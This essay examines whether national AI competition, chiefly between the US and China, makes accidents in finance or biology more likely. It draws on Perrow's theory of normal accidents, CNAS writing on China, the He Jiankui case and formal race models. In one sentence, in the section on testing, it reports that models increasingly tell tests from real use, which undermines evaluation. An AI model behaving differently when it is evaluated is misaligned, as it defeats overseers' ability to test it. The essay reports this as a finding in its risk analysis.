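# Whether national competition in AI makes accidents in finance or biology more likely

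## What the claim says and how it could be tested

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. Governments write national plans for it, pay for research and treat a lead in it as a source of economic and military power. Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which a few companies build. Some analysts argue that this competition makes a serious accident more likely, because a country that fears falling behind will test less and deploy sooner. They often cite finance and biology, where a failure can do harm far from where it began.

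The argument has two versions. In the rivalry version, competition makes every participating country less careful. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a research institute in Washington, argued that nations that believe they are in a military AI race could cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. It also rejected "arms race" as a description of what countries are actually doing, so a mistaken belief in a race may be enough to make them less careful. In the neglect version, one careless country endangers all the others, however careful they are. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers take this view of China in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). By contrast, Arnold and Toner wrote in *AI Accidents* (2021) that China faces the same accident risks as other AI powers, which they saw as an opening for cooperation.

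Either version can be true without the other. A country can be careless even without a competitor, because its regulators are weak or its officials hide bad news, and two careful countries can pressure each other to rush. The remedies for the two problems partly conflict. If rivalry is the problem, the countries need an agreement that lets them slow down together, or something that makes coming second less damaging. If one country's neglect is the problem, the others need defences against failures from abroad, early warning and perhaps ways to share safety techniques. Some would add that the others should stay well ahead of the careless country, but that would make things worse if rivalry is the problem.

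### Accident, misuse and systemic effect

An accident is harm that nobody intended, including harm an AI system does when it acts outside its instructions. Misuse is harm that a person intended and used AI to bring about. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, and *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a crash that is close to the line. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

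The crash counts as an accident because nobody intended the death, even though the engineers chose the danger. Some people find that label too forgiving. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), one participant put negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage suits this question better because the claim about rivalry is largely about negligence, and a definition of "accident" that excluded negligence would leave very little to test.

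A systemic effect is damage that spreads from where a failure occurs to a whole market, population or set of services. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" more broadly, to include changes to labour markets and to human autonomy.

### The causal chain

The argument is that national rivalry creates pressure to move fast, which leads to less testing or earlier deployment. This then causes a failure, and the failure spreads. Any one of these steps could be false even if the others are true.

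The best evidence that rivalry creates pressure would be dated decisions in which a ministry shortens a review and gives the foreign competitor as its reason, or a company does the same in an internal memo. Speeches are weaker evidence, because officials also invoke a rival to win money for things they wanted anyway. The link would look doubtful if a temporary lead turned out to be worth little, as an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues is the case for the United States and China. According to the essay, weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and AI capabilities are even easier to copy, so neither country can win the contest for good. But this is an argument about what governments ought to believe, and governments that believe otherwise will still hurry.

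Pressure then has to reduce care. A waived check, a shorter test period or a smaller safety staff would count, provided that the change came after the pressure rose. Few rules prevent such cuts. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management for general-purpose AI remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes reliable testing before release harder. This complicates the measurement, because a developer could test for as long as before and learn less, which might look like haste from outside.

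Companies can also become less careful for reasons unrelated to a race. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (about 2001), the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving its premiums between currencies than by insuring property well. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors signed up riskier buildings, and the public suffered the additional fires and explosions.

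To show that reduced care caused a failure, an investigation has to identify the missing check and show that it would have caught the fault. The Uber inquiry comes close to that standard, but many inquiries do not. Perrow explains that investigators find conditions A and B at the wrecked plant and blame them, but don't look at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Similarly, a list of hurried AI projects that failed proves little unless it also includes the hurried projects that went well.

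Whether a failure spreads depends mostly on the conditions around it. Arnold and Toner's risk factors include systems that act too fast for people to intervene, and single models used in many places at once, where one error repeats everywhere. AI agents, which plan and take actions with tools under limited human direction, can turn an error into a series of actions before anyone looks. Open-weight models can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone, so the developer cannot recall a faulty copy. In 2000, however, date errors in old software did not set off the worldwide cascade that many people had feared. Some systems still failed after a great deal of repair work, including cash machines, traffic lights and power plants, but Perrow observes that the failures stayed isolated.

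Testing the chain on a single case means asking whether rivalry between states reduced care, whether the reduced care caused or enabled the failure, and whether the failure could spread. In the Uber crash, the competitors were other companies, not states. The reduced care did cause or enable the failure, since the missing brake would have prevented the death. The failure could hardly spread, because although a whole fleet can share one flaw, each crash affects only its own stretch of road.

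### National and commercial competition

National competition is rivalry between states for the lead in AI, while commercial competition is rivalry between companies for customers, investors and staff. The distinction matters because many of the best-known examples of dangerous haste are commercial. Arnold and Toner illustrate competitive pressure with the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft without machine learning that Boeing developed and tested under extreme time pressure to match a comparable Airbus model. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Because Boeing is American and Airbus is European, a researcher who sorted cases by the competitors' nationality would count this one as rivalry between countries, even though Boeing was hurrying to sell aircraft.

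Corporate and national competition are also easy to confuse in AI. CNAS puts "corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures" into a single item in its list of conditions that affect safety. That is reasonable for a checklist, but a test has to separate the two. This is hard because American developers compete with each other and with Chinese developers at the same time, over the same kinds of product. A company that would have hurried anyway also has good reason to mention China when it asks a government for lighter rules.

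A study can separate the effects of national competition from those of competition between domestic companies if it finds times when only one of them changed. It could check whether release dates move after a domestic competitor's launch or after a Chinese competitor's, and whether companies hurry just as much in a market that foreign rivals cannot enter. It could also look for cases where a government granted an exemption, set a deadline or gave money, and cited the foreign rival as the reason.

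The last of these deserves the most weight, because national rivalry can work through commercial rivalry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that legislatures, agencies and courts can restrain a dangerous contest between companies at home, but no authority above states can restrain a contest between them. If a government holds back its regulators for fear of losing to another country, engineers may skip a test because of commercial pressure, without ever thinking about the foreign rival. Separating national from commercial rivalry too strictly would miss this effect.

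### The missing comparison

Saying that rivalry made an accident more likely means comparing the world with one in which people developed the same technology without the rivalry. The hardest part of the test is that nobody can observe that second world. With few leading countries and only one contest, there are also few cases to compare. Rivalry has also grown alongside the models' capabilities, the money behind them and the number of users, any of which could raise the number of accidents by itself.

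Serious accidents are also rare, which makes the claim harder to test. Suppose that one deployment in a hundred fails seriously without rivalry and two in a hundred fail with it. A researcher would need about 2,300 comparable deployments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Catastrophes are far rarer than that, so accident counts will provide little evidence for a long time. The earlier links between competition and accidents are more promising to study, because test periods and waived checks leave records.

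The 2022 draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* describes the state of knowledge in similar terms. Many studies have found that people take more risk when they compete and when others bear part of the loss. Researchers have paid much less attention to when this effect is strong or weak in technology races between states, for instance how it depends on who is ahead or on how much performance a safer design gives up. Formal race models and laboratory experiments create the missing comparison artificially, and history offers imperfect substitutes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 booklet from the Federation of American Scientists, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim suggest that policymakers ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether it will arrive before the time to act has passed. Evidence on the effect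 of rivalry may well not arrive in time.

### Why some systems fail even when people are careful

Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that accidents can happen even when people are careful. He based it on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. In his account, four things went wrong at once. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any of them separately. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

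Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In his sense, a system is complex when its parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that carries waste heat from one stage back to another is complex, while an assembly line is not. A system is tightly coupled when one step follows another so fast that people cannot intervene, and there is little slack and no substitute for a part that fails. A dam is tightly coupled, though it is simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a bad decision can wait. In systems with both properties, small failures combine into something that nobody understands in time. Perrow includes nuclear plants and banking and financial systems in this group.

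In its pure form, such an accident can happen without hurry or a serious mistake by anyone, so ending national rivalry would not eliminate it. But Perrow adds that pressure to produce increases the number of small failures. If haste doubles the chance of each of four independent faults, the chance of all four happening together rises sixteenfold. He also thinks that most accidents are simpler, in that a component fails and somebody could have prevented it. He counts the Bhopal chemical disaster, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and Chernobyl as avoidable, because designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes. If rivalry does reduce care, its effect should appear first in preventable accidents like these.

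Perrow concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign some of these systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They object that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices, which do add complexity. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify systems and loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The criticism seems right, but rivalry makes these remedies harder to adopt. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and do it more efficiently, and a competitor who fears losing will be slow to give up that advantage.

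### Finance and biology as systems

Perrow named global financial markets and genetic engineering side by side as recent additions to the world's risky systems. They fail very differently.

| | A trading failure | An escaped pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Minutes or less, through orders, prices and shared software | Days to weeks, from host to host |
| Means of stopping it | An exchange can suspend trading; a firm can switch off a program | Isolation, treatment and vaccines slow it; nobody can switch it off |
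| What people can undo | Exchanges can cancel some trades; central banks can lend to firms short of cash | Deaths are final, and a strain that establishes itself may stay |

The finance column describes a fault in trading. A banking crisis can last for years, and the jobs and firms it destroys do not return when prices recover. Still, a market has an owner and opening hours, and someone has the authority to close it.

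An epidemic leaves time to act, so it is not tightly coupled in the sense of speed. There is slack even earlier, since a dangerous design on a computer harms nobody until someone builds it in a laboratory and it gets out. But the time is useful only if people notice the threat, and the first cases of a new disease can be mistaken for an ordinary illness. Biology also lacks a limit that has kept many industrial accidents small, because a pathogen that passes between people multiplies as it spreads, while a gas cloud thins. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. Perrow writes that none became a disaster like Bhopal because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood without warning.

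The same cut in testing is therefore more dangerous in biology than in finance. An exchange that approves a faulty trading program can still halt trading when prices swing wildly, which partly makes up for the skipped testing. With a transmissible organism, most of the protection has to be in place before release.

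## The argument that a serious accident is likeliest in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, two researchers at CNAS, gave the neglect version its best-known form in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. They point out that governments feared nuclear war during the Cold War, but the worst nuclear catastrophe happened at the Chernobyl power station. They argue that, similarly, engineers could cause an AI disaster by mistake while attention goes to autonomous weapons, and that this would most probably happen in China. Drexel developed the argument with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis*, and CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) repeats it with a different remedy.

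The argument has five premises:

1. A country that is trying to catch up with a leading power accepts more risk than the leader does.
2. Censorship stops Chinese society from learning from its disasters.
3. Chinese officials hide bad news, so small failures grow into large ones.
4. The Chinese public is unusually optimistic about technology.
5. The Chinese state is pushing for speed in AI.

Drexel and Kelley conclude that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China". Only the premise about catching up needs a rival.

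### Disasters that people forget and disasters that officials hide

Drexel and Kelley argue that American society learns from accidents because the press reports them, the public gets angry and lawmakers tighten the rules. Their most recent example was Ohio, where legislators were working on new safety rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023. They write that the Communist Party in China suppresses such news and routinely falsifies death tolls, which produces "disaster amnesia". The public cannot demand change, and business owners who expect no consequences become careless. Some accidents did become public, including toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Officials then found scapegoats and announced reforms, which Drexel and Kelley believe did little for public safety.

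That judgement is hard to check because Drexel and Kelley don't give accident rates from before and after each reform. The Ohio example is also weaker than it looks, because three months after the derailment the bill was still under discussion and had not yet improved railway safety.

There is much better evidence that Chinese officials hide bad news. In the 1990s at least one million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports to protect their careers. Many of those officials later won promotion. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the virus infected more than 8,000 people around the world and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another such cover-up. Even so, after the first recorded case of COVID-19 in Wuhan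 in December 2019, the government took until 20 January 2020 to acknowledge that the virus could spread between people. By then seven million people had left the city. The authorities also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to publish what they knew.

These cases show that concealment can let a failure spread across borders, but they don't show amnesia. The $850 million suggests that the government remembered SARS well, and that local officials still had reasons to keep quiet. The cases also don't show that accidents start more often in China. SARS passed to people from animals, and nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, although Drexel and Kelley think a high-tech accident may well have caused it. In both epidemics, the documented cover-up came after the first infections.

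Concealment would also do more harm in some fields than in others. With a pathogen, a delay of a few weeks can be enough for a local outbreak to spread. In a trading crash, everyone sees prices fall within minutes, so a cover-up would come too late to do much more damage. But managers can hide a bank's losses for years while the losses grow.

### Optimism about technology

As evidence of Chinese optimism about AI, Drexel and Kelley cite a survey that the polling firm Ipsos published in 2022. Nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the highest share of any country surveyed. In the United States 35% thought so, one of the lowest shares. Drexel and Kelley also quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who said that his government lives with AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

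Optimism about a technology does not imply neglect of its risks, however. A passenger can think that flying is safe because engineers inspect the aircraft carefully. Joe Webster, who edits a newsletter on China and Russia, interviewed both authors soon after the essay appeared. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley accepted part of this point, saying that optimism alone did not necessarily make China more dangerous. She was worried about its causes, among them a loose safety culture and the suppression of news about disasters. But in that case optimism is a symptom of the other problems, and treating it as a separate premise counts the same evidence twice. The optimism may also have a more innocent cause, which the essay mentions. China escaped poverty during a period of rapid technical progress, and people may like technology because it made them richer.

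The survey also polled the general public rather than the engineers and managers who decide whether to run another test. Drexel and Kelley mention surveys in which engineers at American AI laboratories seemed at least as concerned about safety as other Americans. They have no matching survey of Chinese engineers, so they are comparing the staff of American laboratories with the population of China.

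Opinion in China has also become more mixed since 2022. *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Chinese academics, engineers and commentators who increasingly doubt that AI will rescue the economy and who warn against relying on it too much. Kelley told Webster that few people in China spoke publicly about the dangers of AI and that whistleblowers had essentially no protection. The growing criticism weakens her first point but not her second, because an academic who questions a technology in general takes a smaller risk than an employee who reports a particular accident.

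### Haste and the country that is behind

China does want to develop AI quickly. Its government aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley estimate that it invests tens of billions of dollars a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, the national AI plan grew out of China's success with state-led development in fields such as 5G mobile networks. But the leaders who made the plan had surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation in mind, and did not foresee generative AI. So the plan's ambition is weak evidence of how China would treat frontier models.

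A newer plan bears more directly on accidents because it concerns how AI is used. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* reports that the Communist Party wants to bring AI rapidly into six critical sectors of the economy and complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within a decade. If similar systems are put into many sectors quickly, a fault they share could do damage in more places. Transformer also lists a property crisis, an ageing population and low consumer confidence as domestic problems that AI might ease. Those problems could lead the government to hurry even if it were not thinking about the United States.

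Drexel and Kelley use examples from China's history to illustrate the danger of haste. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong collectivised farms and had farm tools melted down to feed industry. Officials hid the first signs of trouble, and an estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. In the 1990s China rushed into commercial satellite launches, and in 1996 a rocket hit a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people. Drexel and Kelley also cite newspaper reports of crumbling dams, schools and housing built under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

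Few of these cases involve a race with a rival state. The launch business competed for customers, and the reports on the Belt and Road projects concern bad construction. The Great Leap Forward fits somewhat better, because Mao had promised to overtake Britain in steel production. China's nuclear testing is the clearest product of rivalry on their list. They attribute nearly 200,000 premature deaths from radiation to it, but they use it as an example of censorship. It would also be an odd reason to single out China, because the United States and the Soviet Union exposed people to fallout from their own tests.

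The examples are also hand-picked rather than a representative sample. Perrow's complaint that accident inquiries ignore similar plants without accidents applies to countries too. A fair test would compare whole industries in China and elsewhere, using accidents per flight for airlines, per reactor-year for nuclear power and per kilometre for high-speed rail. Drexel and Kelley's own examples of what a failure involving software might look like come from outside China. They mention the 2010 flash crash on American markets, the drug researchers who used AI to propose 40,000 toxic molecules, and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017 that infected computers across the world.

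The remaining premise, about catching up, is the only one that connects the argument to national competition. Drexel and Kelley state it as a general pattern, that ambitious challengers usually have a much greater appetite for risk than established powers. Drexel and Withers make a narrower claim, that the countries most willing to take risks have been those that saw themselves as slightly behind. They conclude that the American lead may be a strategic advantage and still raise the overall risk of a catastrophe, because Beijing feels that it is losing. If they are right, the danger in China depends partly on what the United States does, not only on defects in the Chinese system.

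### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a scientist in southern China, had secretly edited the genes of human embryos. Twin girls born from them were the world's first gene-edited babies. He Jiankui had wanted to make them resistant to HIV. Drexel and Kelley write that he probably failed and may have made the girls more vulnerable to influenza, cancer and other diseases. They treat the experiment as an example of a Chinese tendency to push ahead at full speed.

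The official reaction to He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment gives this argument some support. Drexel recalls in *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, a 2025 essay for The New Atlantis, that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first called the experiment a "splendid triumph". The government imprisoned He Jiankui only after an outcry abroad. A scientist in China could reasonably have concluded that success would bring praise as long as foreigners did not object.

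But the case is weak evidence that national rivalry makes accidents more likely. He Jiankui worked in secret, so the state probably did not hurry the experiment along. Getz, Dellaire and Baylis (2018), in *Jiankui He*, quote the American gene-editing researcher Sam Sternberg, who had long suspected that scientists somewhere would rush to claim the "prize" of being first. That is competition between individual scientists, which exists in every country with good laboratories. Nie and Pickering (2018), in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 2*, question the habit of treating such cases as proof that China is the West's "radical other", a place where bioethics hardly matters. The medical damage was also not a systemic accident, since it had little chance to spread when an edited gene can pass only to the twins' descendants.

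### The 2024 report and its definition of a catastrophe

Drexel and Withers placed the claim about China inside a broader framework. They sort the dangers of AI into four "dimensions" of safety:

- **New capabilities**: what AI lets people do, including abilities that emerge unexpectedly or that nobody notices until after release.
- **Technical safety challenges**: systems that pursue the wrong goal, break down in unfamiliar conditions, fall to deliberate attacks or make decisions that nobody can explain.
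- **Integration into complex systems**: operators who trust automation too much or lose their own skills, and tight coupling.
- **Conditions of development**: competitive pressure from companies and states, deficient safety cultures and too little spending on safety research.

They expect most catastrophes to come from combinations of these factors. For example, a badly understood model is more dangerous when a company is rushing to put it into a power grid.

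They base their case against China almost entirely on the conditions in which AI is developed there. They accept that China faces the same technical problems as everyone else, and that both countries are affected by competing with each other. In their section on safety culture, they argue that Chinese research funding rewards risky approaches and that the country's record in space and biotechnology suggests a catastrophe is much more likely there. They also acknowledge some recent signs of concern in China about AI safety.

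The argument also depends partly on how Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe. They classify crises by how well a state can respond. An emergency or a disaster needs a local or regional response, while a catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and has effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". The same accident could therefore be a disaster in a country that handles it well and a catastrophe in one that handles it badly. If China mismanages crises more often, it will have more catastrophes by this definition, even if its engineers cause no more accidents than engineers elsewhere. The cover-ups of SARS and COVID-19 are good evidence for that conclusion, but poor evidence for the stronger claim in the 2023 essay that the accidents themselves are more likely in China.

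Drexel and Withers wrote in June 2024 that deep-learning systems did not yet directly and significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one field, or at least not in any obvious way. They warned, however, that some serious risks might arrive soon.

### Weighing China against the United States

Drexel and Kelley concede that disasters could strike anywhere, and that the United States faces a high risk of costly failures because it leads in developing new capabilities. This concession is larger than they make it sound, because the chance of a serious accident in a country depends on how many dangerous systems people there build and use, as well as on how careless they are with each one. If American developers put five times as many such systems into use as Chinese developers, each Chinese system would have to be more than five times as likely to fail for an accident to be more likely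 in China. If Chinese secrecy also doubled the damage from each failure, the expected damage in the two countries would be equal when a Chinese system was two and a half times as likely to fail as an American one. Drexel and Kelley estimate none of these quantities.

They do answer the objection that China is behind. They argue that its companies can steal or copy an advanced model, remove its safety features and combine it with other tools, which can bring out dangerous abilities its makers did not expect. This is plausible, but people in any country can do the same with a model they manage to obtain. They also argue that many of China's AI rules exist mainly to keep companies obedient and competitive.

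### Genomics and the case for a larger lead

The recommendations changed considerably over two years. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley wanted the United States to promote global safety standards, watch for dangerous work in advanced laboratories abroad and restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China. They also wanted American companies and the government to improve their own safety efforts. In the interview with Webster, Drexel supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. *Catalyzing Crisis* added that the United States should prepare for AI catastrophes that begin abroad. These recommendations all fit a situation in which one country's neglect is the problem.

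In *Promethean Rivalry*, CNAS still counts China's safety culture as probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, though this is not the paper's main emphasis. It recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as possible and talk less about risk when it promotes American AI abroad. CNAS reasons that China is unlikely to cooperate, so near-equal capabilities would probably set off a race to the bottom in norms. It also thinks that developing countries dislike the American focus on danger, which lets China win them over and export its own safety culture. CNAS responds to the fear that a race for supremacy would itself be unsafe by arguing that the race is already under way and that no better option is feasible. That may be true, but it doesn't answer whether racing harder makes an accident more likely.

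Genomics is one of the report's main examples of norms at risk. In his New Atlantis essay, Drexel describes Evo 2, an AI model trained on almost nine trillion nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) from across the living world, and language models that design new gene-editing proteins. He fears that China will use such tools for eugenics. BGI, a large Chinese genomics company with heavy state support, has looked for the genetic basis of intelligence, and Reuters found that it had developed a prenatal test with the Chinese army. These worries are serious, but they are mostly about deliberate acts rather than accidents. A government policy of selecting embryos for intelligence would be no less objectionable if every procedure worked perfectly. AI-designed gene editors could even reduce the risk of accidents, since Drexel expects them to make fewer unintended cuts.

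Published replies have paid more attention to the strategy than to the evidence about accidents. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* largely agrees with Drexel and calls for special visas for Chinese AI researchers willing to defect. By contrast, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of using the idea of an arms race to discard the strict safety thresholds of the nuclear age, and cites Drexel and Kelley among those who treat rapid adoption as a measure of American advantage. That description fits their 2023 essay poorly, because they asked for more safety work in the United States, and would fit *Promethean Rivalry* better.

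The larger problem is that the premise about catching up is in tension with the later remedy, a bigger American lead. If a country that feels slightly behind takes the greatest risks, a bigger lead helps only if China responds by slowing down or giving up. China could instead take bigger risks to close the gap, or copy more powerful American models and remove their safeguards.

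## Models and experiments on racing and safety

Researchers have tried to use formal race models to work out whether a larger American lead would make an accident less likely, which depends partly on incentives. A modeller specifies what each competitor wants, knows and can choose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. Because the results follow from the modeller's assumptions, researchers can use a model to show under what conditions rivalry could reduce care, but not to show that it has done so.

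### The basic model

Most later work builds on a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the precipice*. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

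A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Capability and safety count equally in the score, so Δ = 0.3 means that the laggard can draw level by accepting 30 percentage points more risk than the leader. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race. Its choice follows in three steps:

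1. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. The laggard's AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
2. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and that outcome is worth 1 − e to the laggard. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. The laggard holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

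The leader therefore chooses safety Δ/e, or 1 if Δ ≥ e, which matches the result in the paper. With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%, the same effect as doubling the lead. With the original lead, the leader takes full precautions once enmity is 0.3 or lower.

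The laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader, but it never wins this version of the race, so its carelessness never causes the disaster. It does harm indirectly, by forcing the leader to hurry. If the United States is ahead of China, the model therefore implies that the accident would happen in the United States, the opposite of what Drexel and Kelley concluded.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

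| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, while a team that can see a close rival has a strong reason to do so. More competitors usually increase the risk too. With five teams instead of two, the 67% in the top right corner rises to 83%.

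The equations are the same for countries and companies, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies them to firms. National rivalry could change the results by increasing enmity, if governments mind losing to a foreign power more than companies mind losing to a competitor. The model treats the lead as fixed, so a laggard cannot respond to a larger lead by spending more or copying the leader's technology. The favourable result for larger leads therefore does not account for such a response, which is the main objection to pursuing a larger lead.

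### Races between states

In the basic model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning partly a matter of chance. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a better performance improves a state's odds. A state whose performance is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time if m = 1 and 86% of the time if m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the basic model is the extreme case in which luck plays no part.

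Races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less to the outcome. If the outcome is mostly luck, a state that skips precautions takes on more risk but barely improves its chance of winning. This suggests that states have less reason to cut corners early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

Letting states see each other's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because neither expects the laggard to catch up, but states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. So the earlier finding that information is harmful holds mainly for races with a high m, in which a small advantage settles the outcome.

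They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice both sides run tests along the way, and either side's test can go wrong. Because part of the danger then comes from the other state, each state gets less protection from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. In the version where neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, two fully hostile states whose precautions matter equally choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered. The assumption that either side can cause a disaster best fits accidents during development, and it makes rivalry look worse.

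The paper's historical examples are suggestive, but they mostly show governments spending more and moving faster. Apart from the first atomic bomb test, they contain little evidence of skipped precautions. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily on the project and tested a bomb in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and his colleagues never quite stopped worrying about it. In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

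*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the draft on international races from the first section, models a race in which states have the option of waiting. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Its knowledge improves by chance over time, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

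Whether the laggard waits to deploy depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind it is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying early. In that case, the danger falls when the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by taking a short cut.

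This result is the best formal support for Drexel and Withers's claim that countries slightly behind take the greatest risks. But it holds only when enmity is high, and the risk-taking comes from a country's position in the race, not its political system, so an American laggard would behave the same way. The result also complicates the case for a larger lead. A lead large enough to make the other side give up reduces the danger, but a smaller one can increase it. Nobody knows how large that lead would have to be between the United States and China.

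In the same model, safety research can make the race more dangerous. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version when a single deployment has less than about a 17% chance of ending in disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, and they deploy only a weaker version once they are level. A small safety improvement that lowers the risk per deployment from just over 17% to just under it therefore raises the total risk, because the laggard starts to deploy. Larger improvements reduce the total risk. Where there are several equilibria, these figures describe the safest one, so actual rivals could do worse.

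*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose between racing to develop superintelligence and pausing. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. There are four possible outcomes, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains. Both states pause, both race, or each does what it expects the other to do. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The laggard would then look more careless to an outsider, even if each state would do the same in the other's position.

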